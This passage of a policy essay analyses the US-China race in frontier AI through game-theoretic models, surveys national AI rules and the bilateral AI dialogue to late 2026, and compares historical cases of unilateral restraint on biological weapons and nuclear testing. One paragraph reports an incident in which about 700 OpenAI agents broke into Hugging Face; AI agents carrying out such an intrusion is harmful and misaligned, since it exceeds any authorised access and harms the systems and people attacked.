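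Some people on both sides want to break this pattern. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said that week that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be almost impossible but also unnecessary at first. The two presidents could create political room by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. In Putnam's terms, this could widen both win-sets, because officials could more easily defend a limit at home if the rival also considered it sensible.

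### Racing too fast or regulating too much

A government that misjudges or ignores the national interest can regulate AI too much or too little. Suppose a limit on AI costs the country 10 and prevents harm worth 30 if AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, but none otherwise. The limit benefits the country on average if the chance that the critics are right is above one third.

A leader may weigh the two sides differently. If half of the harm would come after the leader leaves office, they count a benefit of 15 instead of 30 and act only when the chance is above two thirds. When the chance is between one third and two thirds, the country races even though this is against its own interest. A mistaken belief that a rival is close behind, or pressure from companies that would bear the cost, can have the same effect.

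But voters might also not see half of the cost. A patient who dies because the limit delayed a cure by a few years has no way of knowing it, so nobody votes against the government for it. A leader who counts a cost of 5 instead of 10 imposes the limit when the chance is above one sixth, so the country over-regulates when the chance is between one sixth and one third. Companies may encourage over-regulation if a rule would burden their competitors more than themselves. Governments can also regulate for their own benefit. For example, Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values," which protects the Communist Party more clearly than it protects the public from dangerous AI.

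A popular rule can fail to reduce the danger from AI. A town that rejects a data centre may keep its electricity prices down, but AI is no safer if the company builds in the next state. If the company builds abroad, the country may lose some of its lead in AI and be no safer.

A legislature can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, but nobody could undo a permanent loss of control over AI. This difference favours caution when the evidence is unclear, unless a rival could use the delay to gain a permanent advantage.

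## What have governments done about AI without a binding agreement?

By December 2026, the United States, China, the European Union and several smaller countries had adopted AI rules that no treaty required. Most of these rules protect people from AI products or keep technology away from rivals. A few require developers of frontier models, the most capable models of the day, to assess and report the dangers. None limits how capable a model a company may build.

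| Measure | Main target | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | Harm at home, frontier models | Binding reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US controls on chip exports to China, from 2022 | Security against rivals | Binding | Extended November 2026 |
| US executive order on cyber testing, June 2026 | Security | Voluntary for companies | Incomplete |
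| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Frontier models | Binding, fines up to $1 million | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York's frontier AI law, 2025 | Frontier models | Binding, fines up to $3 million | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | Harm at home, political content | Binding | Took effect August 2023 |
| China's labelling rules, 2025 | Harm at home | Binding | Took effect September 2025 |
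| China's AI export controls, October 2026 | Security against rivals | Draft | Exporters must register in advance |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Harm at home, frontier models | Binding, fines up to 7% of turnover | Partly in effect, some rules delayed |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Frontier models, security | Voluntary testing | Active |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024 | Harm at home | Binding, small fines | Took effect January 2026 |
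| Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Mainly economic growth | No penalties | Took effect 2025 |

### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the US federal government has come to overseeing frontier AI development. It used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results with the government. The order gave officials no power to stop a model's training or release, even if the results showed it was dangerous. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to undo any action taken under it that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI.

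*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, treats AI as a race that the United States has to win. It lists more than 90 steps for federal agencies, most of them meant to remove rules, build data centres faster or sell American AI abroad. A few concern safety. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is to test frontier models for national security risks, and agencies are to support research on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan is a policy statement and does not bind companies.

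In June 2026 Trump signed an order that begins to set up classified tests of what frontier models can do in cyberattacks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete" and lists nine agencies with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release. The administration has done some safety work, mostly on dangers that a security agency would recognise, and companies can decline to take part.

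Several states have gone further. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those that also earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including loss of control. All companies covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A year earlier, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

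New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill close to California's law.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban's supporters had defended it as a way to beat China. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the industry's largest political network was still campaigning for a single national standard in the November 2026 elections.

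Trump also resisted AI safeguards when Chinese President Xi Jinping urged them at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

### China

China regulated AI products earlier than the United States did. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must respect intellectual property and personal data, keep illegal content out of their output and uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launching.

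This gives the Chinese government a formal point at which it can block a model's public release, which the American government lacks. But the rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The regulator also mainly checks a chatbot's answers, which reveal little about whether the model could help with a cyberattack or resist its operators' control.

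Since September 2025, online services in China have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 2026, added a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks but left the details to later rules.

China's newest measure concerns its rivals. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps. Technology already public would be exempt, and companies that release open-source models would get simpler licences. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's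 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft could keep a dangerous model out of some foreign hands, but it would not make a Chinese developer more careful at home. A country that wanted only to keep its best technology from competitors might write the same rule.

### The European Union and smaller states

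The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed that August, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must normally evaluate it, reduce any "systemic" risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If a model proves too dangerous, the Commission can make the company restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

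The Act's strictest product rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready and partly to make European companies more competitive. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay doesn't cover the duties on frontier models.

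Britain chose to test models instead of regulating their developers. It set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation covering the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

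South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires labels on generative AI and extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health and energy. It also sets safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties, and its government presented it as a step towards making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI.

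### Has any country slowed frontier development for safety's sake?

None of these governments has capped the size of a training run, ordered a pause or made companies get permission before they build a more capable model. The American bills that would have restricted release failed or lost that provision, and even those bills would have let a company finish building a model before deciding whether it was too dangerous to release.

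The EU's rules come closest to limiting AI development. Most of the leading American companies have signed a code of practice on complying with the AI Act's duties for frontier models. Signatories agree to decide in advance how much systemic risk is acceptable, and to continue developing a model only if it stays within that level. However, each company sets its own level, and the Commission enforces the rules mainly through its control over the European market. A company that never sold a model in Europe could develop it in California or Beijing without breaking the Act, which also exempts military and national security uses.

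American chip controls are designed to slow frontier AI development in China. The US government evidently believes that it can limit computing power and that doing so makes a difference. No government has yet limited its own companies' computing power for safety reasons.

This may be because governments think today's models are not dangerous enough to justify restrictions, in which case they would act if the danger became clear. Tegmark's argument from drug and aircraft standards is compatible with this explanation. Governments may instead see the danger but not want to fall behind a rival, which is Trump's reason for resisting guardrails. The laws alone don't show which explanation is right. The record does show that national self-interest has not yet led any country to hold back frontier AI.

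### Where separate rules look alike

If countries regulate AI in their own interest, governments with very different politics should arrive at similar rules for dangers that fall mainly on their own people. The best example is labelling: China, South Korea and the EU all require some AI-generated content to carry a mark, and each did so without a commitment from the others. Deepfakes that deceive voters or empty bank accounts harm people in the country that requires the labels. Labels also cost little, and a country gives up no military advantage by requiring them.

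A second area of agreement is that frontier developers should write down how they manage severe risks and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The EU, California and New York all require this. California had the most jobs and tax revenue to lose, because many of the companies its law binds are based there. But the leading companies had already published safety plans voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the bill. Because the law made an existing practice mandatory and added little expense, it is evidence only that a government will act alone when the economic risk is small.

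Governments can end up with similar rules by copying one another, without each working out its own interest. Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and California, New York and South Korea later used the same figure. They almost certainly copied it, since no known danger begins at that number. Copying can still serve a government well, because it saves work and spares companies from tracking different thresholds, but four rules with one origin are weaker evidence than four independent decisions that self-interest leads governments to the same rules.

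The same type of rule can also serve different purposes. China's labelling rule helps users recognise fakes, and the hidden mark it requires helps the authorities trace who made them. The EU's transparency rules grew out of consumer protection and fundamental rights.

Rules differ most where governments disagree about what counts as harm. China requires political control of a chatbot's answers, while Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models free of what he called ideological bias. Europe bans some uses of AI that are ordinary police work in China, such as certain forms of biometric surveillance. Countries can tolerate these differences, but gaps in the rules on frontier models matter more because losing control of such a model could harm every country.

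### Where governments gave competition as the reason to relax

Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is the clearest example of a government putting its lead in AI ahead of regulation. The order's reporting and testing requirements cost companies far less than a pause would, but the administration still called them a threat to American leadership. A government that drops even a reporting rule to protect its lead is unlikely to accept a limit on development while it gives that lead the same priority.

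Europe's delay is more ambiguous. The Commission cited competitiveness, but companies also complained, fairly, that the standards they were supposed to meet weren't finished. In August 2025 Trump also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies. Fear of tariffs might lead the EU to postpone a rule even if it thought the rule was good for Europeans and had no hope of winning a race to AGI.

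Chinese regulators softened their generative AI rules between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. The final version requires providers to take "effective measures" to improve the data and puts more emphasis on encouraging innovation. Competition with the United States probably played a part, but the draft would have been unworkable even if China had had no rival.

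Domestic politics explains some changes to AI rules that international competition over AI does not. Colorado is not competing with anyone to build frontier AI, yet it postponed its law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions from February to June 2026 after companies objected to the cost. Companies also threaten to move to other jurisdictions, which is the pressure behind a race to the bottom. A legislator may weaken a bill in response to that threat without considering China.

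Governments have added rules as well as relaxed them. California's law, New York's law and the June 2026 testing order all came after Biden's order was revoked. A company can comply with all three and keep developing at full speed. Measures that do hinder development have so far survived only when they hinder a rival's development.

### How large is the American lead?

The US government justifies both its chip controls and its reluctance to regulate AI by the need to stay ahead. The size of the US lead therefore matters, and it depends on the measure used.

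America's lead over China in AI models is short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The more recent Asia Society estimate of two to three months suggests that China has been catching up. Both estimates compare released models, and American companies have stronger ones that they have not released, so the true gap may be wider. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also reports an American accusation that six Chinese companies copied the output of American models, which the Chinese government calls groundless. If the accusation is right, part of China's progress depends on having American models to learn from, and China would find it harder to take the lead than to stay close behind.

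The US lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times as much as China. Epoch AI found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This compares single sites rather than national totals, but it indicates how much computing power each country could put into one very large training run. China has plenty of electricity, and its main shortage is of advanced chips.

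American policy is meant to keep it that way, but it has been inconsistent. The first broad controls on chip exports date from October 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best, in return for a share of the revenue. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind".

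In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the size of the lead affects the two countries in opposite ways. Suppose the United States has a 60% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice if only its short lead in models counts, and a 90% chance if computing power decides the race. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in months or chips into a probability. The table shows how bad losing control of a superintelligence must be (C, in units of a safe win) before each country does better to pause. The other values are the same as in the earlier example (W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15% risk from racing).

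| American chance of winning | US, if China pauses | US, if China races | China, if the US pauses | China, if the US races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.07 | 6.89 | 2.11 | 10.84 |
| 90% | Below 0 | 0.97 | 3.66 | 16.76 |

If C is 3 and the lead is short, the countries are in the world of Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to. If the lead is long instead, they are in the world of Subversion. The United States then does better to pause whatever China does, but China races even if the United States pauses, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%.

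Chip controls that lengthen the lead may therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down but make China less willing to join it. Amodei's combination of a slower pace and tight chip controls has this problem. The model leaves out the possibility that a country with too few chips would be unable to race even if it wanted to, which counts in the controls' favour.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

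The US and Chinese governments began discussing AI before Trump returned to office. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first intergovernmental dialogue on the subject, according to *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024). That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

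Talks resumed under Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to the commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, both better known for their work on tariffs than on AI safety, led the American and Chinese sides of the trade talks.

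At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical. Both say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The American version calls it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, although the Chinese text still says AI. The name does not mean that the two governments have discussed limits on superintelligence itself.

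Neither text requires anyone to test a model, delay a release or limit a training run. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements also left out who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident and what either side should do after an alert.

An incident in July 2026 shows why those details matter. A group of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The published terms don't make clear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing. A government might prefer to stay silent, because a warning would reveal a weakness in its own company's safeguards and something about what the company's models can do. But if the attack had reached Chinese computers without a warning, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate act by the American government.

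A working channel could reduce that danger. In the earlier example, false alarms had about a 40% chance of ending a truce within ten rounds. If the channel cleared up half of them, that chance would fall to about 22%. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two sides to accept that they share some vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

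Earlier hotlines give reason for caution about the AI channel. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by mistake according to Washington, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The two countries also have no AI truce yet for the channel to protect. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the competition to change little because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

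Officials and commentators have proposed a fuller agenda. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that they first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Any of these would be a larger commitment than the two governments have made.

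It is unclear whether the next session took place. The governments had scheduled it for November, but by 17 November they had not announced a date. Washington might count Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November as that session, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue and the White House had promised an exchange "by" November. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month and did not report that it had happened.

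In Shenzhen the two presidents repeated their disagreement, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's position there is more informative than his reluctance in September, because a government that feared only falling behind should welcome a rule that also bound its rival. Trump opposed global rules as well as new American ones, which suggests either that he would rather race than have both countries hold back, or that he did not believe China would keep to a rule it had accepted. A preference for racing would make the game a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock from the American side, while distrust of China could occur in a stag hunt.

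Xi's position is easier to take while China is behind in AI. A country that is short of chips loses less from a mutual slowdown than the leading country does, and China has objected to measures that would stop it catching up. Its foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and China has more support there than in talks between two powers. This doesn't mean Xi is insincere about safety, but he has called for human control of AI without offering any limit on Chinese development, so China has not yet had to give anything up.

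The new result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved". That goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system is "involved", and a strike by a drone that chooses its own target may not count as a "major" operation. Neither government has described any way to check what the other's military does.

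Each government also had reasons to accept this rule on its own. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and no ruler wants a machine to start a war without permission. Oye's warning about apparent cooperation applies here, because neither government seems to have been tempted to refuse. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and added that American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

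## When did a state give up a weapon alone, and how did its rivals respond?

No government has yet held back its own frontier AI for safety reasons, but several have given up weapons, or stopped testing them, before a rival promised to do the same. Historians know most about the American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969, because most of the documents are public. They know much less about why the Soviet Union secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme about two years later.

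### What the United States gave up in 1969

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1942, when its British allies feared a German germ attack. By the late 1960s the Army had stockpiled seven agents: two lethal bacteria, three microbes that make people too ill to fight, and two toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, describes the programme in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), a review of a history by Ed Regis. In the largest of a series of trials over the Pacific in 1964, an aircraft released a 32-mile-long cloud of infectious bacteria. The cloud stayed infectious for more than 60 miles as it drifted, so a similar attack could have covered whole cities.

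Soon after President Nixon took office in January 1969, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered one in May. The review took about six months and involved every relevant agency. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the United States for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and a nerve gas test in Utah had killed 3,000 sheep the year before.

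A panel of the president's science advisers concluded that biological weapons had little military value. Infected troops could fight for days before falling ill, and a change in the wind could ruin an attack. The panel recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons to deter a biological attack by threatening one in return. They also wanted offensive research to continue in case a Soviet discovery took the United States by surprise.

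Nixon sided with the scientists. He thought nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." American planners also worried that biological weapons were cheap enough to become a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would let a small country threaten a nuclear power. Other governments might not bother to build them if the United States declared them useless. Renouncing them would also be good public relations during an unpopular war.

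Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he added toxins the following February. The United States destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s and kept only defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

In public, Nixon said that biological weapons were unpredictable and could cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". The trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably, and none of the agents in the arsenal spread from person to person. He finds it plausible that Nixon was trying to mislead other countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having. There was still a case for giving up the weapons, because one that could kill everyone in a city added little to the security of a country that could already destroy the city with a missile.

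### Was it a sacrifice?

The American government judged that it lost very little by giving up its biological weapons. Suppose the arsenal added 2 to American security if the Soviet Union had biological weapons and 1 if it did not, because nuclear weapons provided most of the deterrence either way. If giving up the arsenal discouraged other countries from building their own, and this was worth 4, the United States gained a net 2 or 3 by acting alone. The Joint Chiefs thought the arsenal added more than this example assumes, and keeping it would have been the better choice if it had added more than 4.

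If Nixon's assessment was right, giving up the weapons was America's dominant strategy. Soviet leaders faced a different choice because they could build an arsenal in secret, without hurting their reputation or encouraging anyone else to copy them. The table ranks the four results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number first.

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union builds |
|---|---|---|
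| United States holds back | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
| United States builds | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

In the only equilibrium, the United States holds back while the Soviet Union builds. The United States would prefer Soviet restraint, but rebuilding its arsenal would make it worse off. The American rankings of these outcomes follow from the reasons the government gave at the time, while the Soviet rankings are a guess based on what Moscow did.

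### The secret Soviet expansion

Britain had also given up its biological weapons, and it proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first but changed its position in 1971. The text that Washington and Moscow negotiated left out the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction.

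The Soviet Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Soviet scientists set out to genetically engineer germs to resist antibiotics and vaccines. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could start producing thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. The Soviet military had no way to deliver the weapons to the American mainland south of Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

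Much of the Soviet biological weapons work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, puts its cost at 1.5 billion roubles or more in its first 15 years, a small sum compared with the cost of nuclear weapons research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme.

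American deception may have encouraged part of the Soviet expansion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by mid-year.

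Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas argued in their history of the Soviet programme that Moscow increased its production of anthrax weapons because it wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the deception affected only how much anthrax Moscow produced.

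*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) looks for causes inside the Soviet Union. Soviet biology was behind the West's, and scientists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering had an incentive to promote its military uses. How the Soviet government chose weapons and the foreign threats it perceived also contributed. The official documents are still secret, so this explanation depends partly on former employees who were too junior to know how the leadership made decisions. But the Soviet Union had begun its programme in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. American restraint therefore probably did not cause the expansion, and keeping the American arsenal probably would not have prevented it.

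### What the lack of inspections cost

Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after the treaty was signed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about it but denied it, while his military officials lied to him about it.

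President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories. Talks on the visits failed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could say whether offensive work continued there.

America's example and a treaty without inspections therefore failed to restrain its main rival, the Soviet Union, and for years the United States did not know how badly. It could tolerate not knowing because its nuclear weapons helped to deter a Soviet biological attack whether or not it knew about the Soviet arsenal. A country that gave up its main deterrent would have no such protection against a rival that cheated. Inspections might have helped Moscow too, by showing that the double agent's reports were false.

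Regis calls Nixon's decision one of the "grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others continued their programmes in secret. Tucker finds this too harsh. He thinks many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. That is plausible, although nobody can know how many programmes the decision prevented. The decision could still be worthwhile without Soviet restraint, because its main purpose was to discourage smaller countries from seeking these weapons.

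Within a decade of the treaty, genetic engineering had also cast doubt on the finding that biological weapons had little military value, by raising the possibility of more effective ones. Defensive research gave the United States some protection against surprise, but a government that gives up a weapon because it works poorly may face a harder choice once someone improves it.

### A halt to nuclear tests that lasted almost three years

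Nuclear tests mattered more to military planners than germ weapons did. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Senior Pentagon officials believed that testing kept the United States ahead in nuclear weapons. But fallout from the tests was frightening people around the world, and President Eisenhower wanted to improve his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he had told his advisers in 1954.

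The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing at the end of March 1958. That summer, experts from both sides concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most sizeable tests. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test more weapons before that date.

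The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days after the talks began. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) said that this freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue its own halt for the time being. This was more forgiving than tit-for-tat, and it worked, because the Soviet tests stopped. When the American commitment expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the country was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) added that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue, so the United States had never stopped developing new weapons.

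The halt weakened as relations got worse. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended hopes of agreement at a summit that month. France, which had not joined the halt, first tested a nuclear weapon that year. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was testing secretly underground, and by July 1961 Americans favoured new tests by two to one. Generals on both sides were pressing their leaders to resume testing.

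The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, resumed nuclear testing first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. President Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere, partly because he was trying to negotiate. Together, the two sides carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

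As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the country that ended the nuclear testing moratorium gained a head start, because it could prepare and choose when to resume testing. The Berlin crisis also meant Khrushchev had less future cooperation to lose. However, the moratorium had lasted nearly three years without a treaty, inspectors or penalties, even though the American military considered testing vital.

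### Kennedy stops atmospheric tests in 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to reduce the danger of war. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Khrushchev told an American envoy that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, and Soviet authorities let newspapers print it in full.

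The two governments and Britain signed a treaty eight weeks later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Burr and Montford explain that the Americans had wanted to ban underground tests too, but could not agree with the Soviets on inspections. An underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites of unexplained tremors. They had earlier asked for 20 visits a year, based on checking 20% of these tremors, which implies about 100 such tremors a year on Soviet territory.

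The chance of catching a cheat depended heavily on the number of visits. Suppose a country carried out five secret tests in a year, inspectors chose sites at random from about 100 unexplained tremors, and a visit to a test site always revealed the test.

| Visits a year | Who favoured this number | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The United States, at first | 67% |
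| 8 | The United States, later | 34% |
| 5 | Kennedy's lowest offer | 23% |
| 3 | The Soviet Union | 14% |

Even a 14% chance might deter a government that feared exposure, and inspectors could do better than random selection by choosing the most suspicious sites. But conservative senators wanted a system that nobody could evade. Khrushchev also had a reason to refuse, since inspectors, he later wrote, "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." In the race models, too, a country that is behind may prefer that its rival not know how far behind it is.

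Limiting the treaty to tests that each side could detect from abroad avoided this dispute. It also reduced what each side gave up. Both had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, and both could keep improving their weapons through underground tests. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that only energetic testing "in all environments" could secure American superiority. They eventually supported the treaty, on condition that the White House meet their demands on testing and monitoring.

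Kennedy could also point to direct benefits for Americans. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Kennedy feared that China and others would build nuclear weapons and hoped a ban would make it harder, while Moscow had similar fears about West Germany. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the United States was safer with a treaty than without one.

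The treaty ended American, Soviet and British fallout, although France and China continued to test in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow the nuclear arms race. Burr and Montford think it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons, by making underground tests routine. Kennedy's announcement was the kind of small, visible first step that Osgood recommended, but the two sides stopped reciprocating where tests became hard to detect.

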